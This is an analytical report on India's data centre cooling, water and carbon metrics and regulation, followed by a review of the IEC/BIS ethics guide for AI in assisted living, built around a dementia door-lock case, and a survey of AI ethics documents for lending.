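*Annual Operation Energy Efficiency Benchmarking of Chilled Water Plants* (2026) is the nearest thing to a large set of published cooling ratios. It reviews 229 cases, 23 of them data centres, and divides the heat removed in a year by the electricity used by chillers, pumps and cooling towers. It leaves out the electricity used by room fans, so its figures are higher than a cooling ratio for the same building.

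In the hottest climate zone, where even the coldest month averages above 10°C, the median was 4.59 before improvements and 5.29 after. Most large Indian cities would fall in this zone. The "before" figure is more reliable, because 71% of the studies that tried to improve the running of existing plants relied on simulation. Plants in the hottest zone did slightly better than those in colder ones, even though chillers work harder in hot weather. One likely reason is that most of the plants cooled offices, shops and stations, which need little cooling in winter and so gain little from cold air. A data centre produces heat all year, so it can use cold winter air for cooling.

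Unlike ISO/IEC's document, some grading schemes for these plants set pass marks. In an American benchmark listed in the review, a ratio of 5.0 or more is "excellent". Singapore's top grade requires more than 5.41 for large plants, and a Chinese standard requires 5.7 in the hottest zone. The example site has a cooling efficiency ratio of 4.0, but it would score just under the American benchmark's 5.0 if it were measured at the water pipes and without its room fans. A buyer who copies one of these grades into a contract should either leave the room fans out of the calculation or set a lower number.

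## Judging a data centre by cooling, energy, water and carbon figures

A data centre can have an excellent cooling efficiency ratio (CER) and still take millions of litres from a city that is short of water, because the ratio includes only heat and electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) also leaves out water use. Neither figure changes if the operator switches from buying solar power to buying coal power.

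Two further measures cover water and carbon, but all four are ratios, so they don't show the size of the site. A 100-megawatt (MW) data centre that uses half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing takes 1.2 million litres a day. A 1 MW site that uses two litres per kWh has a ratio four times worse but takes only 48,000 litres a day.

### Water and carbon usage effectiveness

Both measures cover 12 months and divide by the energy the computing equipment uses, as PUE does:

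WUE = water used (litres) ÷ computing energy (kWh)

CUE = carbon dioxide emitted (kilograms) ÷ computing energy (kWh)

Lower is better for water usage effectiveness (WUE) and for carbon usage effectiveness (CUE). If all the electricity comes from the grid, the carbon figure follows directly from PUE:

CUE = PUE × carbon dioxide emitted per kWh of grid electricity

India's grid emitted 0.710 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in the 2025 financial year, down from 0.774 in 2014, according to the trade article *Smart energy management*. At the 2025 rate, a data centre with a PUE of 1.5 has a CUE of 1.07. If its computing equipment draws a constant 100 MW, it emits about 0.93 million tonnes a year. Diesel burned in backup generators adds to that.

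Switching off idle servers can worsen a data centre's PUE, WUE and CUE, even though the site uses less electricity and water in total. A part-empty hall scores badly in much the same way.

### Two cooling designs for the same site

Most large cooling systems get rid of heat in one of two ways. An evaporative system sprays warm water through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. A dry system keeps its water in sealed pipes and blows outdoor air over them. In an Indian summer the air is much hotter than the water in a cooling tower, so the compressors in a dry system use more electricity.

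Take the data centre from the earlier cooling example, with computers that use 8,760 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year and 800 MWh of power losses and lighting. Either design has to remove 9,560 MWh of heat. The inputs below are assumptions, not measurements from a real pair of sites:

- The cooling ratio is 5.0 for the evaporative design and 3.0 for the dry one.
- The cooling tower uses 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat it removes from the data centre. Most of this evaporates, and the operator drains the rest to stop salts building up.
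- The dry design needs 200,000 litres a year for topping up and cleaning.
- All the electricity comes from the Indian grid, at 0.710 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

| Over one year | Evaporative | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling electricity (MWh) | 1,912 | 3,187 |
| Total electricity (MWh) | 11,472 | 12,747 |
| Water (million litres) | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | 8,145 | 9,050 |
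| CER | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| PUE | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| CUE (kg per kWh) | 0.93 | 1.03 |

The evaporative design performs better on cooling, energy and carbon but much worse on water. A buyer who looked only at cooling and PUE would choose it. An expert interviewed in The Secretariat's *Cloud Ambitions, Ground Realities* described the choice as "creating one problem while you're trying to solve another".

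The dry design suits a water-stressed city because it saves 17 million litres a year, roughly what 350 people use at 135 litres each a day, the usual planning figure for Indian cities. A site a hundred times larger would save enough for 35,000 people. Where water is plentiful and the grid relies heavily on coal, the evaporative design is a better fit, since it avoids 905 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

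Many Indian sites have both problems. The choice there should usually depend on water, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while a litre of water matters far more in a dry city than beside a large river. An operator can also cut carbon by buying renewable power. If 51% of the dry-cooled site's electricity counted as emission-free, its CUE would fall to 0.51, well below that of the evaporative site on ordinary grid power.

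Coastal sites are an exception because they could evaporate desalinated seawater, which would cause much lower emissions than dry cooling. The dry design uses about 75 kWh of extra electricity for every 1,000 litres of water it saves, while desalinating the same amount of seawater typically takes 3 to 4 kWh. However, the desalination plant costs money and has to dispose of its brine. Sites in inland cities could use treated sewage. In both cases, WUE would stay at about 1.96 if the operator counted all the water, even though the site took none of the city's drinking water.

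These results depend heavily on the inputs. *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues, 2026) gives about two million litres a day for cooling a 100 MW site, which is 0.83 litres per kilowatt-hour if the computers use the full 100 MW. At that rate, the evaporative design would need only 7.3 million litres. If warm-water liquid cooling raised the dry system's ratio to 4.0, its extra carbon emissions would fall from 905 tonnes to 339.

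Neither WUE nor CUE, as calculated here, includes the water that power stations use. If the extra electricity for dry cooling came from a coal plant that used three litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the plant would use 3.8 million litres, over a fifth of what the data centre saved. That water would normally come from a different river basin, so the city would still be better off.

### What to ask for

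| Who is judging | Figures to ask for | What the ratios alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yearly electricity, carbon dioxide, and water by source, plus all four ratios | The combined demand of several sites on one reservoir or substation |
| Buyer | All four ratios for the same 12 months, with the computing load | A good PUE that depends on heavy water use |
| Resident | Litres taken on the busiest day, the source, and generator hours | Summer peaks, noise and diesel fumes |

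Annual averages are least useful to residents because they don't show peaks in demand. Cooling towers need the most water in the hot months before the monsoon, when reservoirs are low, and dry systems draw the most power on the hottest afternoons, when homes are running air conditioners.

### How fast the demand is growing

India had about 1,575 MW of data centre capacity in August 2026, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to a minister's reply to Parliament reported in Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres*. Tripathi and colleagues cite market forecasts of 4,500 to 6,500 MW by 2030. The Central Electricity Authority, the government's power planning body, expects data centres to need about 17,000 MW by 2031–32. An earlier official estimate for the same year, in a reply published by the Parliament of India, was 13,600 MW.

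The figure of 6,500 MW in 2030 is hard to reconcile with 17,000 MW a year or two later. The official figure is for power demand, which includes cooling, but that explains only part of the difference. Planners are probably counting announced projects that may never open.

Data centres used about 0.5% of India's electricity in 2024, and Tripathi and colleagues expect that share to more than double by 2030. The minister's figure of "less than 1 per cent" refers to their share of the country's installed power capacity. Both shares are small, but the load is concentrated. Mumbai, Hyderabad, the Delhi area, Bengaluru and Chennai hold nearly 65% of data centre capacity, according to a Rubix Data Sciences report cited in Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026).

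*Smart energy management* notes that India has 18% of the world's people but 4% of its freshwater, and that data centres cluster in the country's most water-stressed cities. Some large sites in Mumbai and Chennai use seawater for cooling, but sites under 5 MW rely mainly on the municipal supply.

Tripathi and colleagues repeat a doubtful market estimate that Indian data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2024. Even if 1,500 MW of computers had run at full power all year, that would be more than 11 litres per kilowatt-hour, far above what a cooling tower needs. Scaling up their own figure for a 100 MW site gives about 11 billion litres for the whole country. The larger number may include water used at power stations, or it may be wrong, and nobody can tell which without reports from the sites.

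Most of the people Tripathi and colleagues consulted thought the risk to water supplies was low to medium. This is weak reassurance because the researchers completed only 24 consultations, mostly within the industry, and could not get any policymakers to take part.

### The protests and the official reply

In April 2026 the IT ministry said it had received no concerns about data centres' water use, according to Construction World's *Water Consumption by Data Centres in the Country*. By October residents had protested in Mumbai and in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh.

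People living near Amazon's site outside Mumbai objected to its noise and its strain on power and water. In Visakhapatnam, environmentalists say Google's $15 billion project threatens wildlife and improperly uses temple land. Both companies deny wrongdoing and say their technology keeps resource use low, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026). Efficiency figures could help with the dispute over power and water, but not those over noise, wildlife or land.

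In September, an unnamed senior government official told Business Standard that the fear of data centres draining water supplies was "flawed" and based on old evaporative cooling systems. The official argued that new sites recirculate water in closed loops and need almost none from day to day, and said the government was working to make all new data centres operate this way.

The argument is sound for a fully dry system, as the example shows, but it leaves out the extra electricity such a system uses. The term "closed-loop" can also mislead, because a sealed loop may carry heat from the processors to a rooftop cooling tower that still evaporates water. WUE measured over a year would show the difference.

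The official's account of Visakhapatnam also raises doubts, because two of the statements in it are hard to reconcile. The official said the data centres there would mostly use industrial wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated water, but also that all their industrial demand would be met from industrial allocations of water from the Godavari and Polavaram river diversions. Sites that needed almost no water would hardly need either arrangement. Residents could reasonably ask for a written estimate of how many litres would come from each source.

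### What operators must do now

India has no national law specifically for data centres or their water use (Shetty and Chandra, 2026, *Green data centres in India*). Operators must still follow general rules on buildings, pollution and groundwater.

On 6 August 2026 the environment ministry told Parliament that AI data centres "do not, per se, require" environmental clearance. The headlines made this sound like a broad exemption. In fact, as ThePrint's *AI data centres do not need environment clearance, Centre tells Parliament* (2026) reported, a data centre needs prior clearance if it is part of:

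- a building project with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area; or
- a township or area development of at least 50 hectares, or with at least 150,000 square metres of built-up area.

The first threshold is 20,000 square metres across all floors, which is less than three football pitches, so many large data centres will cross it. A state authority then examines freshwater availability, a water balance report and plans for reusing wastewater. The thresholds depend on area, not power or water use, so a small, densely packed building could use a lot of power and still avoid this review.

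State pollution boards enforce the Water Act of 1974 and the Air Act of 1981. Groundwater users must follow national guidelines from 2020, updated in 2023, according to NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres*. The Bureau of Energy Efficiency, which runs India's energy-saving programmes, recommends but does not require treated wastewater for cooling towers.

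The building energy code covers new commercial buildings with a connected load of 100 kilowatts or more, according to the Ministry of Power's *Establishment of Energy Usage Benchmarks* (2025). It uses benchmarks in kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. This measure works for offices but is a poor test for data centres, because an operator who fits more computers into the same room will score worse even if the cooling improves.

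In June 2026 the Ministry of Power's *Draft Notification* (2026) proposed a compulsory energy rating for new office, commercial and residential buildings of 20,000 square metres or more. Owners would have to earn at least three stars under the government's scheme, or an equivalent private rating, and display the result. States could penalise owners who did not comply. The draft does not name data centres, so the ministry would need to say whether they count as commercial buildings. The rule would not cover existing data centres.

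In the August reply reported by Indian Infrastructure, the minister listed the Indian Standards for PUE, CUE, WUE and the cooling ratio among the measures that "collectively provide a framework" for the sector. None of the rules described here requires an operator to publish those figures.

### State incentives and the promised national policy

State governments have more influence than these rules suggest, because they offer developers land, tax relief and cheaper power. By February 2026, fifteen states had policies to attract data centres, but only five of those policies included explicit sustainability provisions, according to Tripathi and colleagues.

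In June 2026 Maharashtra, whose capital is Mumbai, lowered the green power requirement for its special data centre parks from 100% to 51%. Shetty and Chandra attribute the change to the difficulty of getting renewable power around the clock. For the dry site in the example, it would raise CUE from zero to 0.51. Gujarat also requires 51% and supports desalination plants built for data centres. Karnataka's policy for 2026 to 2031 aims for tighter checks on power and water, according to Kava and Karunakaran in *Karnataka's new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus*.

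On 14 October 2026, Jitin Prasada, India's junior IT minister, said the government was rolling out a data centre policy and wanted to stop the industry from pushing up household electricity bills. He did not describe the policy's contents or give a date, and no text had appeared by the start of December.

On the same day NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, launched a framework for states to assess proposed data centres. The think tank asks states to check long-term water supplies and grid capacity before approving a project. States could also tie incentives to measurable results, including sustainable use of resources, according to webindia123's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to link incentives* (2026). NITI Aayog does not intend the framework as another layer of regulation, so a state eager for investment can ignore it.

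In August, however, the government had said it would rely on existing laws, standards and policies instead of an AI-specific framework, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026). The new policy may therefore combine those rules without adding many duties.

### Europe's duty to report

The European Union has gone further by making operators disclose their figures. According to the European Commission, a 2023 directive requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report on their energy performance, and a 2024 regulation specifies what they must send to a European database. The figures include energy and water use, PUE and WUE, but operators do not have to reach a minimum score.

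Compliance was hard to measure in the first round of reporting, in 2024. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) compared the number of data centres that reported with an estimate of how many existed in each country, so any compliance rate depends partly on that estimate. The study also had to separate reporting sites above 500 kilowatts from smaller ones, check how many of the submitted figures were valid, and fill gaps from other sources. The round produced average PUE and WUE figures by country and size of site, which India does not have, but it was not a complete count.

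DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, argued in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) that the data were too thin to set minimum standards until several rounds of reporting had given a reliable baseline. It also warned that water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another. The industry has an obvious interest in delay, but the two-design example supports that warning, since a strict PUE limit on its own would push operators towards evaporative cooling.

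In June 2026 the European Commission said it would develop minimum standards for new and existing data centres, with an assessment of the need for them due by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). In July it published a draft energy label with grades from A to G. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reported that the first labels were due by 15 August 2027, unless member states or the European Parliament blocked the draft.

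The label would grade PUE and WUE separately, so readers could see the trade-off between energy and water. For water, an A requires 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour or less, and anything above 1.00 gets a G. The evaporative design would get a G if all its water counted, and the dry design would get an A. For PUE, an A requires 1.15 or less and anything above 1.90 gets a G, so both designs would fall in between.

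India could copy Europe's reporting duty without writing new measurement standards, because it has already adopted the ones it needs. It would first need a list of the sites that must report, which Europe lacked. State governments could start the list with developers that receive incentives, by paying them only if they publish their annual electricity and water totals along with the four ratios.

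## Reviewing AI for older and disabled people with the notified ethics document

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) adopted IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023, the 25-page guide that headlines call an "AI ethics standard". It covers only AI used in active assisted living (AAL), such as fall detectors and health monitors. Developers can use its guidelines as checklists when they design and introduce these systems, but it has no clause on testing a product.

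A care company, a hospital or a family can also use the guide to question a supplier. It helps them see where two reasonable aims conflict, such as keeping someone safe and letting them go out, but someone still has to choose between them.

### What a systems reference deliverable is

Technical committees with narrow subjects write most IEC standards. A monitored home needs many of these standards at once, for its sensors, network, alarms and medical records. According to IEC's *System committee activities*, the committees developed their standards separately and with different models in mind. Systems committees help make the whole collection easier for industry to use.

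Such a committee normally produces a systems reference deliverable, which ISO/IEC (2024) define in their procedural rules as guidance on using standards in the committee's field. Its clauses can be normative, meaning that anyone applying the document has to follow them, or informative. A systems committee can write a full International Standard only with special permission and in exceptional circumstances.

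The committee approved the ethics guide as a technical specification, so it is not an International Standard. The IEC uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or lacks enough support for a full standard. India nevertheless adopted the guide as an Indian Standard, and a buyer who sees the IS number could easily think the text is firmer than the IEC intended.

The IEC's systems committee on active assisted living (AAL), which wrote the ethics document, dates from 2015. *Development of SRD 63416*, Hajime Yamada's 2022 account of the draft guide, lists India among the committee's 14 participating members. Yamada, a professor emeritus at Toyo University, headed Japan's delegation.

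### Why general AI principles were not enough

The committee first examined whether general AI principles from the World Health Organization, the OECD and a European Commission expert group met the needs of care recipients. It decided that AAL needed its own guidelines, mainly because a care recipient's physical and mental abilities decline over time.

Under the general principles, people should decide how they use a technology, know that they are dealing with AI and control their own data. A woman who installs a voice assistant at 70 can do all of this, but at 80 she may not remember that it is listening or understand the settings she chose.

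People's abilities decline on different timetables. Yamada showed a cluster analysis by H. Akiyama that divided ageing Japanese men into three groups, of 19%, 70% and 11%, according to how their abilities changed. A fixed review every five years would be unnecessary for some people and far too late for others. The percentages cover only Japanese men, so they are not a sound basis for an Indian care provider's planning.

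The introduction to the guide adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards says AI systems should be aware of a person's declining abilities and act appropriately. But to notice decline, a system must continually monitor how someone walks, sleeps or speaks. This increases surveillance and brings the software close to making a medical diagnosis. It would be safer for the system to flag a change and leave the assessment to a doctor or care worker who knows the person.

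### The requirements for trustworthy AI

The guide groups its requirements under lawfulness, ethics, and technical dependability. The table applies the main ones to a system that monitors a front door.

| Requirement | What the guide asks for | Question about a door system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | People decide how and why they use the technology | Can she refuse the lock but keep the alert? |
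| Dignity | The system respects people, lets vulnerable groups take part in society, and makes clear that it is AI | Does a recorded voice pretend to be her daughter? |
| Fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, including against older and disabled people | Does it work for someone with a walking frame? |
| Privacy | People control who sees their information and how others use it | Who can see when she went out, and for how long? |
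| Well-being | Greater well-being is a main test of success | Does she go out less since the family installed it? |
| Reliability, safety and security | The system works safely throughout its life, even in abnormal conditions | What does the lock do in a power cut? |
| Human oversight | People oversee and control the system | Who can open the door at 3 a.m.? |

In IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The guide uses "shall" for respecting people's dignity and for letting them control their personal information, but "should" for safety and human oversight. This difference probably isn't enough to show that dignity outranks safety, because the wording comes from a table that summarises other bodies' principles. But a supplier cannot cite the table as a reason to put safety first either.

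The guide defines AI as a "branch of computer science", which doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular product contains any. A timer that locks the door at ten every night has no AI but raises the same questions, so the reviewer should ask them anyway.

The guide also distinguishes an AAL user, who uses or benefits from a system, from a care recipient, who receives the care. A son who sleeps better because his mother's door is locked is a user, but his satisfaction with the system is not evidence that his mother is satisfied with it.

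For accessibility, a reviewer can ask the supplier for firmer evidence based on IS 17802, a two-part standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards. The second part covers how to determine whether a product conforms. A supplier can use it to show, for example, whether a deaf person can use the controls.

### Four levels of assistance and five groups of uses

The IEC's online dictionary defines the four levels in Electropedia's *AAL level of assistance* (2023).

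| Level | Help the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minimal | A retired teacher who wears a fitness band |
| 1 | Occasional | A man who needs help for a few weeks after a fall |
| 2 | Help with tasks such as shopping, cooking, housework, medicines or money | A woman who forgets her tablets but dresses herself |
| 3 | Help with basic activities such as walking, washing, dressing or eating | A man who cannot get out of bed alone |

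India's AAL vocabulary, IS 1885 (Part 89) : 2023, follows a 2021 IEC text that predates the IEC dictionary entry of October 2023. A contract that uses the levels should cite that entry, number 871-07-03.

The guide discusses ethical considerations for five groups of uses:

- health and wellness
- managing daily life at home
- social interaction
- mobility
- preventing and managing chronic conditions

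It then summarises the considerations specific to AAL in one table. A second table relates them to ISO/IEC TR 24368, the general overview of AI ethics. The free preview ends before both tables, so a reviewer will need to buy the document to read them.

The guide relies on a separate collection of examples. The IEC (2022) had received 45 by November 2018, from experts in Canada, China, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Britain and the United States, as well as from other standards groups and research projects. India is not on the list, so the examples may not reflect homes such as a flat where three generations and a paid attendant use the same front door.

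### A door that locks at night

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with dementia lives in Nagpur with her son's family. She has left the flat twice at night in the past month. She walks well and can wash, dress and eat by herself, but needs help with cooking, medicines and money. This puts her at level 2.

A supplier offers a system with a wristband and a door sensor. If the software judges that the wearer is about to leave at night, a recorded voice suggests that she go back to bed. If she keeps trying the handle, the system locks the door. She already has a health monitor, which sends her pulse and other vital signs to a centre where a nurse checks any alert.

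The reviewer first writes down what the system does. The IEC collection includes a template for this, with spaces for how critical the system is, the level of assistance, the people and organisations involved, legal issues, data security, privacy and ethics. India adopted the 2020 edition as IS/IEC/TS 63134 : 2020. The ethics guide also cites a 2022 amendment, which the Bureau of Indian Standards still listed as under print on 17 February 2026, so a buyer should check whether the Indian copy includes it.

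The supplier will probably present the system as one product, but the reviewer should list its functions separately: detecting movement, storing a record, alerting the son, speaking to the woman and locking the door. Most of the serious objections concern the lock, and the family may be able to do without it.

### Who consents

Yamada argued that a provider should obtain consent in advance because many AAL systems use personal data. At level 0, the care recipient can easily give consent. At level 3, the provider should ask both the care recipient and a designated person, such as a relative or another substitute decision-maker. Yamada gave no rule for levels 1 and 2.

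The woman in Nagpur falls into this gap, and so will many others like her. People who wander can usually walk, so they often need less physical help than someone at level 3.

A deeper problem with tying consent to these levels is that they measure how much help someone needs, not how well that person can make decisions. A man paralysed by a spinal injury is at level 3 but may understand a contract perfectly, and asking his brother to approve it would insult him. A woman with early dementia may need only occasional help and still not understand what a location record reveals about her.

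A provider should therefore record the level separately from the person's ability to decide. For the woman in Nagpur, someone she trusts could explain each function during the day, when she thinks most clearly, and ask her to describe it in her own words. If she understands the alert but not the lock, she can consent to the alert alone. The provider should ask again after any hospital stay or clear change in her condition, and at least every six months.

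This conversation is best held early, while the person can still take part fully. But agreeing to a door alert at 72 does not mean she has agreed to a lock at 78. Her current behaviour matters too, so if she becomes distressed whenever the voice speaks, the family should treat that as an objection, whatever she signed earlier.

### How Indian law differs

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has its own rules on consent for disabled people. *Rule 11 DPDP Rules 2025* applies to those who have a lawful guardian. According to the unofficial DPDP Wiki, the organisation that decides how to use the data must obtain "verifiable consent" from the guardian. Before relying on that consent, it must check that a court, a designated authority or a local-level committee appointed the guardian.

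| Question | Yamada's account of the draft guide | Indian data rules |
|---|---|---|
| When does someone else have to consent? | At level 3 | When a disabled person covered by the rule has a lawful guardian |
| Who can that be? | A designated relative or other substitute decision-maker | A guardian appointed under guardianship law |
| Must the provider also ask the care recipient? | Yes | Rule 11 concerns the guardian's consent |
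| What does the consent cover? | Use of the AAL system | Processing of personal data |

The son in Nagpur might qualify as a designated relative under the guide, but under Rule 11 he would need a formal appointment, because living with his mother does not make him her lawful guardian. The rule also leaves open who should consent for a person with dementia who has no guardian, which is probably common. The family should take legal advice before the son signs for her.

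The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) describes an appointed guardian as acting on behalf of a disabled person who cannot act independently. A provider could meet the data rule with the guardian's signature and never speak to the disabled person. It should follow the guide here and ask that person as well.

The rules cover people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments who cannot take legally binding decisions even with adequate support. An opinion piece in ThePrint criticised the draft for including physical impairment, because a physical disability does not imply an inability to decide. The condition about decisions resolves much of this objection, since it excludes a paralysed man who can take legally binding decisions. But a hurried company could still consider only the disability, just as it could consider only the guide's level.

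Rule 11 is not yet in force. The Data Security Council of India's *FAQs on Children and PwD personal data* gives the starting date as 12 May 2027, eighteen months after the rules were published. A system installed this winter will probably still be running then, so the provider should check any guardian's papers now.

Under the data rules, a guardian may consent to a company storing the times the woman goes out, but that consent does not authorise anyone to lock the door. Wrongful confinement is a crime in India, so a family that plans to use a lock needs advice on that as well as on data.

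### When safety outweighs the wish to go out

Yamada started from the principle that everyone has the right to do things that may put them at risk. In Yamada's example, a care recipient asks for help to go for a walk on a cold day. The AI can allow the walk without telling the family, or refuse it for the person's safety. As the person's understanding declines, the AI has to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and leave them as much freedom as possible.

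This example is useful, but it gives the AI too few choices. The system could suggest a coat, ask a neighbour to go along or tell the family where the person is heading. The example also gives the AI too much authority by letting it make the final decision, which fits badly with the guide's requirement for human oversight.

In Nagpur the danger is more often heat than cold. The family could agree on these responses in advance:

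| Situation | What the system does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, ordinary weather | Nothing | The woman |
| Daytime, extreme heat | Suggests waiting and tells the son | The woman, with someone to go along if possible |
| Night, she approaches the door | Turns on a light and wakes the son | The son, after talking to her |
| Night, she keeps trying and the son doesn't respond | Delays the door for two minutes and calls the centre | A named member of staff |
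| Smoke, fire or a power cut | Releases the lock | Nobody, because the release is automatic |

The system holds the door shut against her wishes only during the two-minute delay. This is defensible if she faces serious and immediate danger, such as a busy road in the dark, does not seem to understand the danger, and has not responded to gentler measures. Someone must also be able to reach her within minutes. If she is alone in the flat and nobody can come, the system should not lock the door, because a fire or a fall could then kill her.

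If the delay is used often, that is a reason to look for a cause. She may be in pain, looking for a toilet or following habits from an old night job. A walk with her son before bed might work better than any lock.

### A nurse at the locked door

Suppose the health monitor detects an irregular pulse at 2.10 a.m. and the centre sends a nurse. The alarm on the wristband wakes the woman, who goes to the door. The other system registers this as a person with dementia trying to leave at night and locks the door. The nurse arrives at 2.35 and can't get in.

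Yamada raised this problem in 2022 and concluded that AAL systems serving the same person must communicate and follow the fail-safe principle, which means going into a safe condition when something goes wrong. This principle is hard to apply to a door, because an open door is safe in a medical emergency but dangerous when the woman is wandering.

Unlocking the door as soon as the centre sends the nurse would leave it unlocked for 25 minutes, with a confused and possibly ill woman beside it. It would be better to unlock it when the nurse arrives, with a single-use code. The centre should also be able to open it remotely for a neighbour or an ambulance crew, and a neighbour should hold an ordinary key in case the network fails.

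The reviewer should test this with both systems running and include a false health alarm, a dead wristband battery, a lost internet connection, a power cut, and a nurse who has the wrong code. If different companies supply the two systems, the contract must state which company fixes a failure between the systems, so that the companies can't blame each other.

Two related IEC documents help only in part. One of the architecture standards India notified with the ethics guide covers how components work together, and its 2024 edition refers to the ethics guide, according to iTeh Standards' *SyC AAL*. The committee's safety guidelines, IEC's *Safety aspects* (2024), have headings for falls, fire, suffocation and eleven other types of hazard, but none for wandering or being locked in. They define harm as physical injury or damage to a person, so a woman who is frightened but uninjured after an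 hour behind a locked door does not count as harmed.

### What evidence to ask for

The family needs to know how often the lock will activate by mistake before accepting it. Real attempts to leave are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose the woman passes close to the door 20 times a day for harmless reasons and tries to leave twice a month. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of real attempts and wrongly reacts to 2% of the harmless movements. These figures are invented, but the supplier should be able to provide real ones.

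| In a 30-day month | Working all day | Working only at night |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless movements near the door | 600 | 60 |
| False alarms | 12 | 1.2 |
| Real attempts caught | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 86% | 39% |

Limiting the system to the night removes most of the false alarms, assuming that she tries to leave only at night. A monitoring centre covering 500 such homes would receive about 230 alarms a day from the all-day version and about 50 from the night version. Staff who deal with 200 false alarms a day are likely to start ignoring them. Either version would miss about 50 real attempts a month across the 500 homes, so families could not rely on it alone.

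The committee's own figures are financial. Yamada cited an IEC analysis of remote health monitoring, with an estimated return on investment of 172% for a scheme that grew to 100,000 patients in five years and 147% for one that grew to 10,000. The analysis used a spreadsheet to estimate returns for the organisation that pays for health services, compared with usual care. A good return for the payer doesn't show that patients were healthier or wanted the monitor, and the figures don't apply to door locks.

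There is also little public evidence that the ethics guide improves products. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of AI tools where users can describe their experience. Its entry for the guide, *IEC SRD 63416:2023 ED1*, has no examples of use, though people may be using the guide without reporting it there. The OECD does not vet the tools it lists, so a supplier cannot treat the listing as an endorsement.

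A supplier with good evidence should be able to answer these questions:

- How many homes took part in the trial, for how long, and were any of them in India?
- Was there a comparison group without the system?
- How many false alarms and missed exits did each home have in a month?
- How many care recipients objected to the system or stopped using it?
- Did they go out less during the day?
- Did carers sleep better, and did fewer care recipients have to move into a care home?

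Comparison groups matter because families usually buy such a system after a frightening incident. The following months might have been calmer even without it, perhaps because a doctor changed a medicine or relatives started paying more attention.

The family can also run a trial with the lock disconnected. For 30 days, the system records each time it would have locked the door, and the son notes what his mother was doing. This would quickly reveal a large number of false alarms but would be much less useful for measuring missed exits. If she tried to leave twice and the system detected both attempts, that would be encouraging, but a detector that misses 30% of attempts would also catch both about half the time.

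### Can a checklist settle the conflict?

The guide lists autonomy, dignity and safety together, but the family cannot use a checklist to decide whether safety or freedom matters more. One reviewer might point to the traffic outside, while another might object to restricting a woman who has committed no crime and wants to go for a walk. A completed form could do harm if the supplier showed it to worried relatives as proof that the product was ethical.

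A checklist can at least require someone to record the conflict and name a person responsible for it. Without a record, the decision often goes unnoticed as a default setting. The engineer assumes the family chose the lock, the family assumes a doctor approved it, and the doctor may not know it exists.

This is a good reply only if the form requires more than ticked boxes. The guide is written mainly for developers, who can make the lock optional and ensure it opens in a fire but have never met the woman in Nagpur, so her family and care provider need a second record about her. They could also consult IEC SRD 63219:2022, on buying and maintaining AAL systems, and ISO TS 25558:2026, on matching smart home products to an older person's changing needs. iTeh Standards lists both, but BIS's committee on assisted living had published neither by mid-February 2026.

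The entry for the lock might read:

> **Conflict:** The lock would keep Mrs D. away from the road at night but would stop her leaving home when she wants to.
>
> **Decision:** The family will use the light and the alert. The supplier will disconnect the lock.
>
> **Reasons:** Her son can reach the door in less than a minute. In a 30-day trial, 12 of the 14 lock signals were false. Mrs D. said she did not mind the light but did not want to be shut in.
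>
> **Responsible:** Her care manager will review the decision in three months, or sooner if she leaves the flat unnoticed.

The son should have a say in this decision but should not make it alone, because he gains from an undisturbed night. The supplier has an interest in selling the lock. A care manager or doctor who knows the woman is a better choice, provided that person has the authority to have the lock disconnected. If nobody will take responsibility for the lock, the family should not use it.

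## Reviewing the ethics of AI in other uses

IS/IEC SRD 63416, the AI ethics guide that India has notified, covers only technology for older and disabled people. It won't help a bank that scores loan applicants with AI, but six other documents apply to lending. Three are international texts that India has adopted. The other three come from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the IT ministry, and CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents.

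Suppose 1,000 people from cities and 1,000 from villages apply to a bank, which approves 600 of the city applicants and 420 of the village applicants. Village applicants are then approved 70% as often as city applicants. Of the six documents, only the TEC standard includes a method for calculating such a gap.

### What each document asks of the bank

| Document | What it demands | Who can check | What it misses |
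|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Nothing; it describes ethical and social concerns | Nobody, since it has no requirements | Any test or limit |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nothing binding; it guides the bank in finding and treating AI risks | The bank's own auditors or a consultant | How much unfairness is too much |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections | A certification body | Whether the approvals are fair |
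| TEC 57050:2023 | A bias questionnaire, a choice of fairness measures and limits, and a test | The developer or an outside auditor | Whether the loans are affordable or the data secure |
| AI governance guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary measures such as transparency reports and a complaints process | Nobody in general; a regulator could adopt parts | Any measurement |
| CERT-In audit guidelines, 2026 | A risk level, an audit across nine subjects, incident reports and logs | Auditors and CERT-In | A limit for the approval gap |

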